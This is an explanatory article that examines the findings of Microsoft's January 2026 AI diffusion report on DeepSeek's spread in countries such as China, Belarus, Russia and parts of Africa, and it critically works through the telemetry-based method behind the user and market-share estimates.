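# DeepSeek's spread in developing countries: the findings of Microsoft's January 2026 AI diffusion report

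## What are DeepSeek and Microsoft's AI diffusion report?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It runs a free chatbot and publishes its models so that other people can run and change them. In January 2026 Microsoft released the report *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, which estimates how many people in each country use generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Part of the report covers DeepSeek, which had gained users in China, Russia and, more surprisingly, parts of Africa.

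### The company and its models

High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund that trades using mathematical models, announced in April 2023 that it would set up a separate AI research company, which became DeepSeek. DeepSeek completed its registration that July, with offices in Hangzhou and Beijing, according to *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026), a profile of founder Liang Wenfeng in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). Many of the early staff were new graduates or still studying. Liang asked one doctoral student, who joined as an intern that summer, to teach him reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The student told the magazine that nobody at DeepSeek had yet worked on it.

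DeepSeek (2025) released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, five days after launching its phone app, and credited R1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. This helps with mathematics and programming. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, and outside testing mostly supported the claim. Song (宋, 2026) recounts in *压力给到梁文锋一边了* that three days after the release, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave R1 a score of 89, which put it in second place behind o1 at 90.

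R1 made DeepSeek known around the world, partly because few people had expected a Chinese company to come so close to the American leaders and partly because DeepSeek described the model as cheaper than OpenAI's. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper that Liang co-wrote and called it a landmark, according to the Associated Press story *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, carried by ClickOrlando. Peer review was unusual because AI companies usually publish their own technical reports without it. Microsoft gave a slightly different account, in which DeepSeek invited independent researchers that September to test the model with a view to publication in *Nature*. The Associated Press version is more plausible, since the paper came out that same month and reviewers do their work before a paper appears.

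DeepSeek has released a new model or an update every few months since then. The most important period for Microsoft's January report is July to December 2025, which began shortly after DeepSeek updated R1 in May and included the release of the V3.2 model in December. DeepSeek released a preview of its fourth generation, V4, in April 2026.

DeepSeek's current model in late 2026 is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, an update to V4.1-Flash, which came out on 10 September. DeepSeek (2026) released the update on 17 October on its website, its app and its service for developers. DeepSeek calls its smaller, cheaper models "Flash" and its larger ones "Pro". When it launched V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro because the new model did better in tests and cost less to run. It said it would send requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Song wrote that V4.1-Pro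 had not appeared by 19 November.

DeepSeek ranks lower than it did in January 2025. Song notes that the October model ranked fourteenth on Artificial Analysis's index later that month, with a score of 32. The scores of 89 and 32 come from different indexes, so they can't be compared directly. The drop from second place to fourteenth is a better measure of the decline, but still a rough one, because several of the models ahead of it may come from the same few companies.

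DeepSeek took no outside investment for its first three years, then raised money twice in 2026. Investors in the second round include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL, and the telephone operators China Mobile and China Telecom.

### The chatbot and the weights

People who talk about "using DeepSeek" can mean quite different things, and the difference matters for any attempt to count users.

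Most people use DeepSeek as a chatbot. They type a question on a website or in a phone app and get an answer from a model running on DeepSeek's computers. The chatbot is free, with no paid version. Developers can also pay to connect their own programs to DeepSeek's computers through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A student who uses a homework app built this way may never see DeepSeek's name.

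People can also run DeepSeek's models without using DeepSeek's computers. A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who then has the list and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI and most of its American rivals keep the weights of their best models private and sell access, but DeepSeek puts its weights on public websites for anyone to download. A model released this way is said to have open weights.

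At release, V4-Pro took up 865 gigabytes and the first V4-Flash 160, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). Even the smaller file is too large for an ordinary laptop's memory, so downloading the main models is practical only for companies, universities and well-equipped hobbyists. With R1, DeepSeek also released six much smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the output of a large one. These need far less equipment but are less capable than the full R1.

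DeepSeek releases its weights under the MIT licence, a short text that originated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that programmers have used for decades. It allows anyone to use, copy, change and sell the work free of charge, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The author doesn't guarantee that the work functions. A telephone company in Kenya, for example, could download a DeepSeek model, adjust it for Swahili and sell the result without asking or paying DeepSeek, which would have no practical means of switching that copy off. DeepSeek released R1 under this licence, and its download page for the current model carries the same one. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, points out that the licence covers commercial use.

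Microsoft and much of the press call DeepSeek's models "open source", but "open weights" is more precise. Under a stricter definition of open source, a developer also releases the training data, or at least a detailed account of it, so that outsiders can try to rebuild the model from scratch. DeepSeek did not release R1's training data.

In November 2026, DeepSeek began to limit free use of its app and website, citing insufficient computing power. Some people hit a daily limit after less than two hours, and the longest text they could enter at once fell to about 40,000 characters, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). The limits did not apply to developers who pay for the API, which has its own rules, as Ji (冀, 2026) explains in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*. They also could not affect anyone running a downloaded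 copy on other machines, because the weights are separate from the chatbot. But people who relied on the app and wanted to pay for more had no subscription to buy. Microsoft's researchers correctly described the chatbot in January as completely free, and it still costs nothing, but heavy users can no longer count on it all day.

### The report and the people behind it

Microsoft published its report, *Global AI Adoption in 2025: A Widening Digital Divide*, on 8 January 2026, along with a summary on its company blog. Its author is the AI Economy Institute, which Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) describes as the company's think tank on the AI economy. The data came from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, whose chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres, spoke to the press about the findings.

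DeepSeek takes up two of the report's 17 numbered pages, plus two paragraphs in the summary. The rest ranks countries by how many of their people use AI, explains why use grew so quickly in South Korea and why the United Arab Emirates leads the world, and ends with a table of estimates by country.

Microsoft has published figures of this kind since autumn 2025. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, a technical paper by Misra, Lavista Ferres and three colleagues dated 4 November 2025, sets out the method. The first *AI Diffusion Report* appeared the same autumn. It looked at who builds AI as well as who uses it, and found that the United States and China together host 86 percent of the world's data centre capacity. Microsoft updated the January report in May with *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), which covers the first three months of the year, and again in September.

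The January report compares the second half of 2025 with the first half. But the ClickOrlando story described the same figures as comparing two three-month periods, which makes the growth look about twice as fast as it was.

Microsoft isn't a neutral observer, because it sells AI products, has staked much of its future on people using them, and banned its own employees from using DeepSeek in 2025. Lavista Ferres told the Associated Press that the lab takes a broader view of the subject. Microsoft's interests don't make the numbers wrong, and the direction of any bias isn't obvious. The company gains little by exaggerating a competitor's popularity, but it may well want governments to take Chinese competition seriously.

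### What the figures measure

Microsoft's basic measure, the AI User Share or "AI diffusion", is the percentage of a country's working-age people who used a generative AI product during the period in question. Someone who tried a chatbot once in six months counts the same as someone who works with one all day. Microsoft's researchers estimate the share from telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, and then adjust for differences between countries.

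The January report is inconsistent about whom its measure covers, referring in some places to the working-age population and in others to the world's population or simply to "people". *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), an AFP report in The Star on the May update, gives working age as 15 to 64. So when Microsoft's researchers wrote that about one person in six worldwide now uses generative AI, they meant one in six people aged 15 to 64.

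Microsoft separately estimates DeepSeek's market share, which is its share of a country's AI use and can be very high even where few people use AI. In Belarus, for instance, Microsoft put DeepSeek's market share at 56 percent and the AI User Share at 8.4 percent. If the market share counts users, fewer than one in twenty working-age Belarusians used DeepSeek.

Microsoft also divides countries into the "Global North", meaning the richer economies, and the "Global South", meaning the developing ones. These labels follow geography only loosely, so Australia and New Zealand normally count as part of the North. The country table in the January report doesn't mark which group each economy belongs to. In the second half of 2025, the AI User Share was 24.7 percent in the North, 14.1 percent in the South and 16.3 percent worldwide, which implies that about four fifths of the people Microsoft counts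 live in the South.

Microsoft measures the gap between the two groups in percentage points, by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. During 2025, Thailand's AI User Share rose 1.6 points, from 9.1 to 10.7 percent, while South Korea's rose 4.8 points, from 25.9 to 30.7 percent. South Korea gained three times as many points, but both countries' shares grew by about 18 percent. A country that starts with a lower share can therefore grow at the same rate as another and still fall further behind in points.

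The report's first headline finding is that the adoption gap, the AI User Share of the Global North minus that of the Global South, widened to 10.6 points during 2025. The second is that DeepSeek grew in markets that Western AI services reach poorly because of legal restrictions, cost or limited access to foreign technology. The ClickOrlando story's opening sentence presented DeepSeek's growth as something that could narrow the gap, although the gap had grown over the same months.

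## Where did DeepSeek gain users?

Outside China, DeepSeek had its largest market shares in a few countries where American AI services face restrictions, above all Belarus, Cuba and Russia. Its shares in Africa were much smaller, though higher than in North America and most of Europe. In all of these places, only a few percent of working-age people used DeepSeek.

### The largest shares

Microsoft printed exact figures for only four countries on the map in its January report. It put DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. The map shows other countries only in colour bands: 5 percent or less, 6 to 10, 11 to 15, 16 to 20, 21 to 25, and more than 25. A separate colour marks countries with too little data.

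The Associated Press story on ClickOrlando put DeepSeek at around 25 percent in Iran and around 23 percent in Syria. Both numbers fall in the same band on the map, so the reporters must have had more precise figures from Microsoft.

The Financial Times charted the ten countries with the largest shares, using data from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026) listed Turkmenistan, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Eritrea after Syria, with Ethiopia at 18 percent and Zimbabwe at 17. If these figures and Syria's are right, Turkmenistan was between 18 and 23 percent and Eritrea was no higher than 17.

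India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, which together have more than two billion people, are not in the chart's top ten. Unless Microsoft lacked data for them, DeepSeek's market share in each was no higher than in Eritrea. Outside China, DeepSeek's largest shares in the developing world were therefore mostly in small or isolated countries rather than the most populous ones.

Microsoft described DeepSeek's adoption as low in North America and Europe and minimal in Israel and South Korea, where it thought established products already met people's needs. It gave no percentages for these places. "Europe" here can't include Belarus and Russia, where DeepSeek had two of its four largest shares in the world.

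Microsoft's researchers wrote that DeepSeek's adoption "surged" in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, Belarus and Africa, but they published only one set of market shares, so the figures don't measure growth directly. It is safe to infer some growth, because few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025. But the figures don't show whether DeepSeek's share in Belarus, for example, was still rising in December 2025 or had peaked months earlier.

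A rising market share doesn't always mean more users. Suppose a country has 100 AI users and 20 of them use DeepSeek. If an American company withdraws and 40 of its users stop using AI, DeepSeek's share rises from 20 to 33 percent even though it has gained no users.

### Conflicting figures for Africa

Microsoft's researchers called DeepSeek's popularity in Africa perhaps the more notable development, but they discussed it without naming any African country or giving a market share for one. The figures people quote come from the press and are inconsistent.

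According to the Associated Press, DeepSeek had between 11 and 14 percent of the market in many African countries, including Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. Criddle reported 18 percent for Ethiopia and 17 percent for Zimbabwe. Both stories were published in January 2026 and credited Microsoft. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, and each of the two countries falls in a different band on Microsoft's map depending on which figure is used.

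Later accounts mostly fit the higher figures. The Financial Gazette's *Microsoft pushes for Africa AI adoption in challenge to DeepSeek* (2026), published in Zimbabwe in March, gave roughly 11 to 14 percent for many African countries but "as much as 20%" for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. The consultancy Global Advisors (2026) put Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Tunisia, Malawi and Madagascar at 16 to 20 percent, and Uganda and Niger at 11 to 14 percent. The trade site Cloud Wars gave 11 to 20 percent for large parts of Africa.

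These accounts suggest that the range of 11 to 14 percent may be right for many African countries, and that the Associated Press may have included Ethiopia and Zimbabwe in that group by mistake. But the evidence is weak. None of the three later accounts explains where its country figures came from, and they may all go back to the same map or to each other. Global Advisors lists the Associated Press story among its references but contradicts it on Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* repeats the figures of 18 and 17 percent, but it was summarising the Financial Times, so it doesn't confirm them. It is safer to treat Ethiopia's share as between 11 and 18 percent and Zimbabwe's as between 11 and 17.

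The figure of 20 percent is harder to accept, because Ethiopia ranked highest among the African countries with enough data in the Financial Times chart, at 18 percent. The 20 is probably the top of the map's 16 to 20 band.

Bright Simons of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, told Criddle that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to establish whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa. He agreed, though, that Chinese open models gave Africans a cheap alternative.

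Even the higher figures leave more than four fifths of the market in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe to other products, though DeepSeek's share is still a good result for a company that was new to almost everyone there. Microsoft's sources on Africa include a Bloomberg article headlined *China's DeepSeek Is Beating Out OpenAI and Google in Africa*. With a share of 18 percent, DeepSeek could be ahead of both companies only if each had less than 18 percent, which would leave nearly half the market to other products. Microsoft's figures don't rule this out, but it seems unlikely.

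### How many people use DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's market share and the AI User Share together give a rough idea of how many people use DeepSeek:

DeepSeek users as a percentage of working-age people = DeepSeek's market share × AI User Share

The table applies this calculation to eight countries, using Microsoft's AI User Shares for the second half of 2025 and the market shares above.

| Country | DeepSeek's market share | AI User Share | DeepSeek users as a percentage of working-age people |
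|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Iran | about 25% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Syria | about 23% | 7.1% | 1.6% |
| Zimbabwe | 11–17% | 7.6% | 0.8–1.3% |
| Ethiopia | 11–18% | 6.8% | 0.7–1.2% |

The results in the last column are not Microsoft's. They depend on the assumption that "market share" means the percentage of AI users who use DeepSeek, which Microsoft doesn't state in its January report. The term could instead mean DeepSeek's share of visits to AI websites, or of the time people spend on them. The Financial Gazette described it as a share of "chatbot use", which could mean any of these.

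The choice matters if DeepSeek's users behave differently from users of other chatbots. Suppose the 56 percent in Belarus is a share of visits, nobody uses more than one chatbot, and DeepSeek's users visit twice as often as users of other chatbots. Then only 39 percent of Belarusian AI users use DeepSeek, and the result falls from 4.7 to 3.3 percent of working-age people. But if many Belarusians split their visits between DeepSeek and ChatGPT, more people use DeepSeek than its share of visits suggests.

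Some of the AI User Shares are also uncertain. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that Microsoft has limited telemetry from Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Ethiopia's figure is a regional estimate, which Microsoft calculated for a group of neighbouring countries with too little data and assigned to each of them. The table is reliable enough to distinguish China from Belarus and Belarus from Ethiopia, but not to rank Russia against Cuba.

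Subject to those cautions, the gap between China and the other countries is much wider in the last column than in the first. DeepSeek's market share in Cuba is more than half its share in China, but working-age people in Cuba are about a fifth as likely to use it, because AI use in general is so much lower there. China also has about three times as many people as the other seven countries combined, so well over nine tenths of the DeepSeek users in the table live in China.

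DeepSeek's market share in Iran is about half its share in Cuba. But a similar proportion of people use it in both countries, 2.7 percent in Iran and 3.0 percent in Cuba, because Iranians are more likely to use AI.

For the same reason, a small share in a rich country can mean as many users per head as a much larger share in a poor one. In South Korea, where Microsoft called DeepSeek's uptake minimal, 30.7 percent of working-age people use AI. If DeepSeek's share there were 5 percent, the top of the map's lowest band, 1.5 percent of working-age people would use it, which is more than the highest estimate for Ethiopia or Zimbabwe. The true share may well be lower, but a map of market shares makes the contrast between Africa and South Korea look far greater than a map of users would.

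DeepSeek may reach a larger share of working-age people in Tunisia than in Ethiopia or Zimbabwe, although the Financial Times chart ranks both of those countries higher by market share. Tunisia's AI User Share is 12.7 percent, almost twice Ethiopia's. If Global Advisors is right that DeepSeek has at least 16 percent of the Tunisian market, then about 2 percent of working-age Tunisians use it.

The numbers have probably changed since. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the full report behind its May update, lists Iran, Belarus and Russia among the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest after June 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, AI User Shares had risen by 31 percent in Iran, 28 percent in Belarus and 25 percent in Russia. If DeepSeek kept the market shares in the table, it would have reached about 5.4 percent of working-age people in Belarus, 4.1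 percent in Russia and 3.2 percent in Iran. But the main text of the May report doesn't mention DeepSeek, so the growth may equally have gone to its competitors.

### Is use in Africa two to four times higher?

Microsoft says DeepSeek's usage in Africa is "2 to 4× higher than in other regions". It doesn't define "usage", list the other regions, or explain how it averaged countries of very different sizes.

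The claim can't be true if the other regions include China, because DeepSeek has 89 percent of the Chinese market and no region could have twice that share. The claim also fails if the comparison is with a world average that includes China. China's AI User Share is 16.3 percent, the same as the world's, so its portion of the world's AI users matches its portion of the world's working-age people, a little under a fifth. If 89 percent of those Chinese users use DeepSeek, they alone make up about 16 percent of all AI users worldwide. The African shares of 11 to 18 percent would then be about equal to the world average or slightly below it.

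The claim is plausible if China is excluded. If the African shares are two to four times those elsewhere, DeepSeek's share in the other regions must be about 3 to 9 percent. That range falls within the two lowest bands on Microsoft's map and is consistent with the description of adoption as low in North America and Europe. It doesn't fit Belarus, Cuba or Russia, where DeepSeek's share is at least twice the highest reported in Africa. DeepSeek's shares in Iran and Syria are also above the African figures.

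This reading also requires "usage" to mean market share. Global Advisors repeated the claim as one about "adoption rates", which most readers would take to mean the percentage of people who use DeepSeek. Microsoft's own data make that version doubtful. Misra and colleagues estimated that 27 percent of working-age people in North America used AI in June 2025, compared with less than 13 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Because AI use was less than half as common there, if DeepSeek's market share were two to four times as large as in North America, the proportion of people using it would be anywhere from slightly lower to almost twice as high.

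## How did Microsoft estimate these figures, and how reliable are they?

Microsoft starts with the proportion of Windows users it observes visiting AI services, then adjusts for people who use other computers, people who use phones and people who have neither. The resulting estimate, called AI User Share, is fairly reliable for countries where many people own computers and share data with Microsoft, but much less reliable for most of the countries where DeepSeek has done well. Microsoft's published method doesn't cover DeepSeek's market share.

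### From Windows computers to a whole country

Misra and colleagues summarise their method in one formula:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

A "desktop device" here means a PC or a tablet. The actual calculation has more steps than the formula suggests.

The researchers first look in the telemetry for visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, and national products such as Alice and GigaChat in Russia. A single visit counts as use, according to the notes in Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes Microsoft's estimates.

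Microsoft leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month, or about three minutes a day. Many of these people do most of their browsing on another device, so including them would make AI use look rarer than it is. Our World in Data makes clear that the threshold covers all tracked activity, so someone who spends two hours a month on a Windows computer and one minute of that on DeepSeek still counts. AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility*, a critical article from an AI newsletter, misreads the threshold as 90 minutes on AI services, which would exclude most casual users.

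The rule may push the estimates up a little. People who rarely use their computers probably use AI less than others, and the technical paper describes no similar filter when the researchers later count devices. If there is none, they apply regular users' rate of AI use to all computers, including rarely used ones.

The next adjustment deals with people who refuse to share data. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, the researchers mix its own figure with the global one:

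adjusted share = w × the country's own share + (1 − w) × the global average

Here w is the country's opt-in rate divided by the global average rate. If users in one country opt in half as often as the global average, w is 0.5. If the observed share of its Windows users who use AI is 10 percent and the global average is 30 percent, the adjusted figure is 20 percent. Countries with above-average opt-in rates keep their observed figure.

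AIport objects that blending countries' figures with the global average flattens the differences between regions and undercounts AI use. The first objection is fair, but the second applies only to countries with above-average use, since blending raises the estimate everywhere else. Misra and colleagues say low opt-in rates are mainly a problem in parts of Europe, but they don't list the rates, so readers can't tell how much of any country's figure comes from the global average.

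### Adjusting for devices and phones

To work out how many people have a computer, the researchers count the Windows devices active each month in a country. They divide that count by Windows's share of PCs and tablets there, which they take from the web statistics company StatCounter, and then by the working-age population. This gives a device ratio, which can exceed 1 in rich countries because many people own more than one machine. They then rescale it:

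device factor = 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio) + 0.1

Nine tenths of countries fall below the 90th-percentile ratio. Suppose that ratio is 95 devices per 100 people, and the lowest ratio of any country is 5 per 100. A country with 95 gets a factor of 1, a country with 15 gets 0.2, and the country with 5 gets 0.1.

The factor therefore differs from the share of people with a device, which is how the summary formula describes it. In this example, the method treats the country with 15 devices per 100 people as having 20, and the country with 5 as having 10. Misra and colleagues added the 0.1 floor because they thought estimates for countries with little technology would otherwise be unrealistically low. That worry is reasonable, but the size of the floor is a judgement, and it matters most in the poorest countries. A floor of 0.05 would roughly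 halve the AI User Share of the country with the fewest devices while barely changing the figures for rich ones.

Shared computers can cause the opposite error, because the method counts a machine in a school or an internet café as one device even though dozens of people may use it. The floor may happen to correct for some of this.

The researchers estimate the number of AI users on phones from StatCounter's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country. They assume that if phones generate 1.5 times as much traffic as computers, 1.5 times as many people use AI on phones as on computers. Finally, they subtract an estimate of the number of people who use AI on both.

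To see how the steps fit together, suppose that 30 percent of a country's Windows users use AI, its device factor is 0.2 and its mobile ratio is 1.5.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI users on PCs and tablets | 30% × 0.2 | 6% |
| AI users on phones | 6% × 1.5 | 9% |
| People who use both | 6% × 9% | 0.54% |
| AI User Share | 6% + 9% − 0.54% | 14.46% |

In this country, 8.46 of the 14.46 points are people who use AI only on a phone. Microsoft has not observed any of them and infers their number from computer use and general web traffic. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on assumptions that are hard to check, in particular that AI use splits between phones and computers the same way as other internet use. The estimate depends most on that assumption in countries where people mainly go online by phone.

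The overlap is also a guess. Multiplying 6 percent by 9 percent gives the right overlap only if people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone, and they surely are more likely. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this and say it could lead to a slight overestimate, but the error could be larger. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the true figure would be 9 percent, and the method's answer would be about 60 percent too high. The true figure is probably between 9 percent and the method's answer, which is close to the 15 percent that no overlap would give.

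To limit the effect of extreme values, the researchers replace a country's mobile ratio with its regional average when the ratio is more than 1.8 times that average. This can produce odd results. Suppose the invented country is in a region with an average ratio of 2. With a ratio of 3.5, it would keep its own figure and have an AI User Share of about 26 percent. With a ratio of 3.7, it would get the regional average instead and have a share of about 17 percent, so slightly more phone use would cut the estimate by a third. The paper doesn't name the countries where they applied this rule.

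### Which months do the figures cover?

The period these figures cover is not entirely clear. Misra and colleagues say they generally combined data going back to late 2024 to smooth out seasonal effects. Their country table puts China at 15.4 percent, while their text says it had reached 20 percent on a three-month average, probably because the table's longer period includes months before R1 came out. Microsoft later published the same 15.4 percent as China's figure for the first half of 2025, so that date label may not be strictly accurate.

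Microsoft's reports also cover periods of different lengths, six months in the January report and three in the May report. The technical paper doesn't specify whether a country's figure counts everyone who visited an AI service at any point in the period or averages the monthly totals. If it counts everyone who visited at any point, a longer period would produce a higher figure even if nobody's habits changed. In that case, Microsoft would have understated the latest growth, because the worldwide figure rose even though the period was shorter.

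### Countries that share one estimate

Misra and colleagues gave a country its own estimate only if it had enough monthly traffic and at least two million people. They grouped the other countries into regions when possible. Their one example is an East African group of eight countries that includes Ethiopia, Uganda and Eritrea. All eight have more than two million people, so they must have had too little traffic for separate estimates.

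Of the 147 economies in the technical paper, 36 have only a regional estimate. Of those, 29 are in sub-Saharan Africa, where just 12 countries have their own figure. The table below groups the 36 by the value they share in Microsoft's January appendix. Only the East Africa group's name comes from Microsoft.

| Group | Countries | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania, Uganda | 6.4% | 6.8% |
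| West Africa | Benin, Burkina Faso, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Mauritania, Niger, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Togo | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Southern Africa | Angola, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| Central Africa | Cameroon, Central African Republic, Chad, Congo, Democratic Republic of Congo | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Central Asia and Afghanistan | Afghanistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan | 5.1% | 5.6% |
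| Northern South America | French Guiana, Guyana, Suriname, Venezuela | 8.3% | 9.0% |

This table includes most of the African countries that the press singled out for DeepSeek's success, including Ethiopia, Eritrea, Uganda, Niger, Malawi and Madagascar. It also includes Turkmenistan. Zimbabwe and Tunisia have their own estimates.

A regional estimate can be far off for a particular country. Zambia and Zimbabwe are neighbours with enough data for their own figures, which were 12.3 and 7.6 percent in the second half of 2025. If Microsoft had pooled them, both would have received a figure in between, hiding a large difference. Microsoft also combined the data from each group of countries before calculating the group's share, so the countries with the most Windows users probably influence the estimate most. Ethiopia's regional estimate of 6.8 percent may mainly reflect people in Tanzania or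 Uganda.

Misra and colleagues also express each AI User Share as a percentage of people with internet access, which produces a strange result for Uganda. It suggests that 66 percent of connected Ugandans use AI, more than in Singapore (61 percent) or the United Arab Emirates (59 percent). Neighboring Kenya, which has its own estimate, is at 22 percent. The Ugandan result comes from dividing a regional estimate of AI use by a national figure for internet access, and that national figure implies that only about one Ugandan in ten is online. Either the regional estimate is too high for Uganda or the internet figure is too low. The researchers left countries with regional estimates out of their own analysis of connected populations.

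The technical paper marks regional estimates with a dagger, but Microsoft dropped the marks from its January appendix. A reader who looks up Nigeria finds 9.3 percent, with no sign that the same regional estimate is used for eleven other countries. The appendix also appears to show eight East African countries each gaining 0.4 points during 2025, but Microsoft measured only one change for the whole group.

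### Russia, Iran and China

Microsoft gives separate estimates for Russia, Iran and China, although its researchers warn that telemetry from these countries is limited. Our World in Data describes these estimates as more uncertain.

Microsoft put Russia's AI User Share at 8.0 percent in the second half of 2025, compared with 13.7 percent in neighbouring Kazakhstan, which has a similar income per person. AIport reports that Anton Gorelkin, a member of the Russian parliament, publicly questioned the figures, arguing that Microsoft had withdrawn from Russia and had very little telemetry left there. A Russian politician has reasons to dislike a low score, but his explanation fits the researchers' own warning. Missing data could lower Russia's figure in a way the adjustments don't fix, because the device count also comes from telemetry. If many Russian computers no longer send data to Microsoft,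 Russia will seem to have fewer computers than it does.

AIport argues that Microsoft's method also records some AI use from Russia, Iran and China in the wrong place, because people there use virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN routes a person's internet connection through another country, which lets them reach services that are unavailable at home. Whether this distorts the figures depends on how Microsoft locates users, which the technical paper doesn't explain. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of American counties, located people by their internet addresses. If the global estimates use the same method, a Russian who uses ChatGPT through a German server is counted as a user in Germany.

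Undercounting VPN users would inflate DeepSeek's estimated market share, because people need a VPN for blocked American services but not for DeepSeek. Imagine a country with 100 AI users, of whom 40 use DeepSeek and 60 use ChatGPT, 30 of them through a VPN. Microsoft would count only 70 users there and estimate DeepSeek's share at 57 percent instead of 40. The same could happen in Belarus and Cuba, which the researchers don't mention in their warning.

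However, the error largely disappears when the two measures are multiplied to estimate how many people use DeepSeek. In the example, the market share is too high and the AI User Share is too low by the same proportion, so 57 percent of 70 users is still 40 people. In countries where many people use VPNs, an estimate of the share of people who use DeepSeek may therefore be more reliable than either figure used to calculate it. But multiplying doesn't correct for Russia's missing computers, which would lower the AI User Share without raising DeepSeek's market share.

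### What the list of services leaves out

The 19 services include two well-known Chinese rivals to DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance. AIport describes Doubao as the reported market leader in China, with more than 100 million daily users. If Microsoft used the same list to calculate market shares, its figure of 89 percent for China is DeepSeek's share of a market that excludes Doubao. Leaving out Doubao would also make China's AI User Share too low, and AIport cites an official Chinese figure more than twice as high.

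The method also misses most AI built into other products. AIport gives the examples of Yandex's browser in Russia and Yuanbao, an assistant available in the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Meta's assistant in WhatsApp may be a more important omission in Africa. The list includes the website Meta.ai, but Microsoft's data from Windows computers would be unlikely to capture questions typed into WhatsApp on a phone.

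Other gaps lead Microsoft to undercount DeepSeek's users. A student who uses another company's chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights won't appear in the figures as a DeepSeek user. If that chatbot isn't on Microsoft's list and the student uses no other AI service, the student won't appear as an AI user at all. The same goes for someone who runs a small DeepSeek model on a laptop, because they don't need to visit a website to use it. Microsoft's researchers argued that open release helped DeepSeek to spread, but they can count as DeepSeek users only the people who go to its own chatbot.

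The figures also miss AI use on private systems inside companies and governments. This probably matters less for a measure of how many people use AI, because many workers who use these systems also visit a public chatbot at some point, and one visit is enough to be counted.

The age range is a smaller issue than it first appears. AIport complains that the figures exclude people under 15 and over 64. Misra and colleagues divide by the population aged 15 to 64, but they describe no step that removes younger or older people from the telemetry, so a 13-year-old who does homework with ChatGPT on a family computer may well be in the data. They argue that children and older people are less likely to use PCs and AI tools, and cite a survey in which only 6 percent of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT.

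### The missing method for market share

The January report maps DeepSeek's market share without explaining how Microsoft calculated it, and the technical paper describes only the AI User Share. The country table in the web version of the report has no column for DeepSeek.

The most likely source of the market share figures is the same Windows telemetry, since DeepSeek is one of the 19 services. If so, some of the problems above don't affect market share, because the device and mobile factors multiply DeepSeek's users and other services' users by the same amount and cancel out in the division. The 0.1 floor, for example, would not affect DeepSeek's share in Ethiopia.

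But the market shares would then describe only people on Windows computers. If Ethiopians mostly use ChatGPT on phones but DeepSeek on computers, Microsoft's figure for DeepSeek would be too high. If the reverse is true, the figure would be too low. Adjusting for total phone traffic can't correct this, because total traffic doesn't show which chatbots people use.

Sparse data are a bigger concern in Africa. Microsoft judged that Ethiopia, Eritrea and Uganda had too little traffic for separate AI User Shares, yet the press reported a different DeepSeek market share for each. If those figures are right, Microsoft must have calculated them country by country from data it considered too sparse for the simpler measure. A market share needs more data because it uses only the people in the sample who visited an AI service. If Microsoft had a random sample of 100 such people in Ethiopia and 18 of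 them used DeepSeek, the usual margin of error would be about 7.5 points, giving a range of roughly 10 to 26 percent. With 1,000 people, the margin would be about 2.4 points. Microsoft may have sampled far more people, but it gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these countries.

### Microsoft's case for its figures

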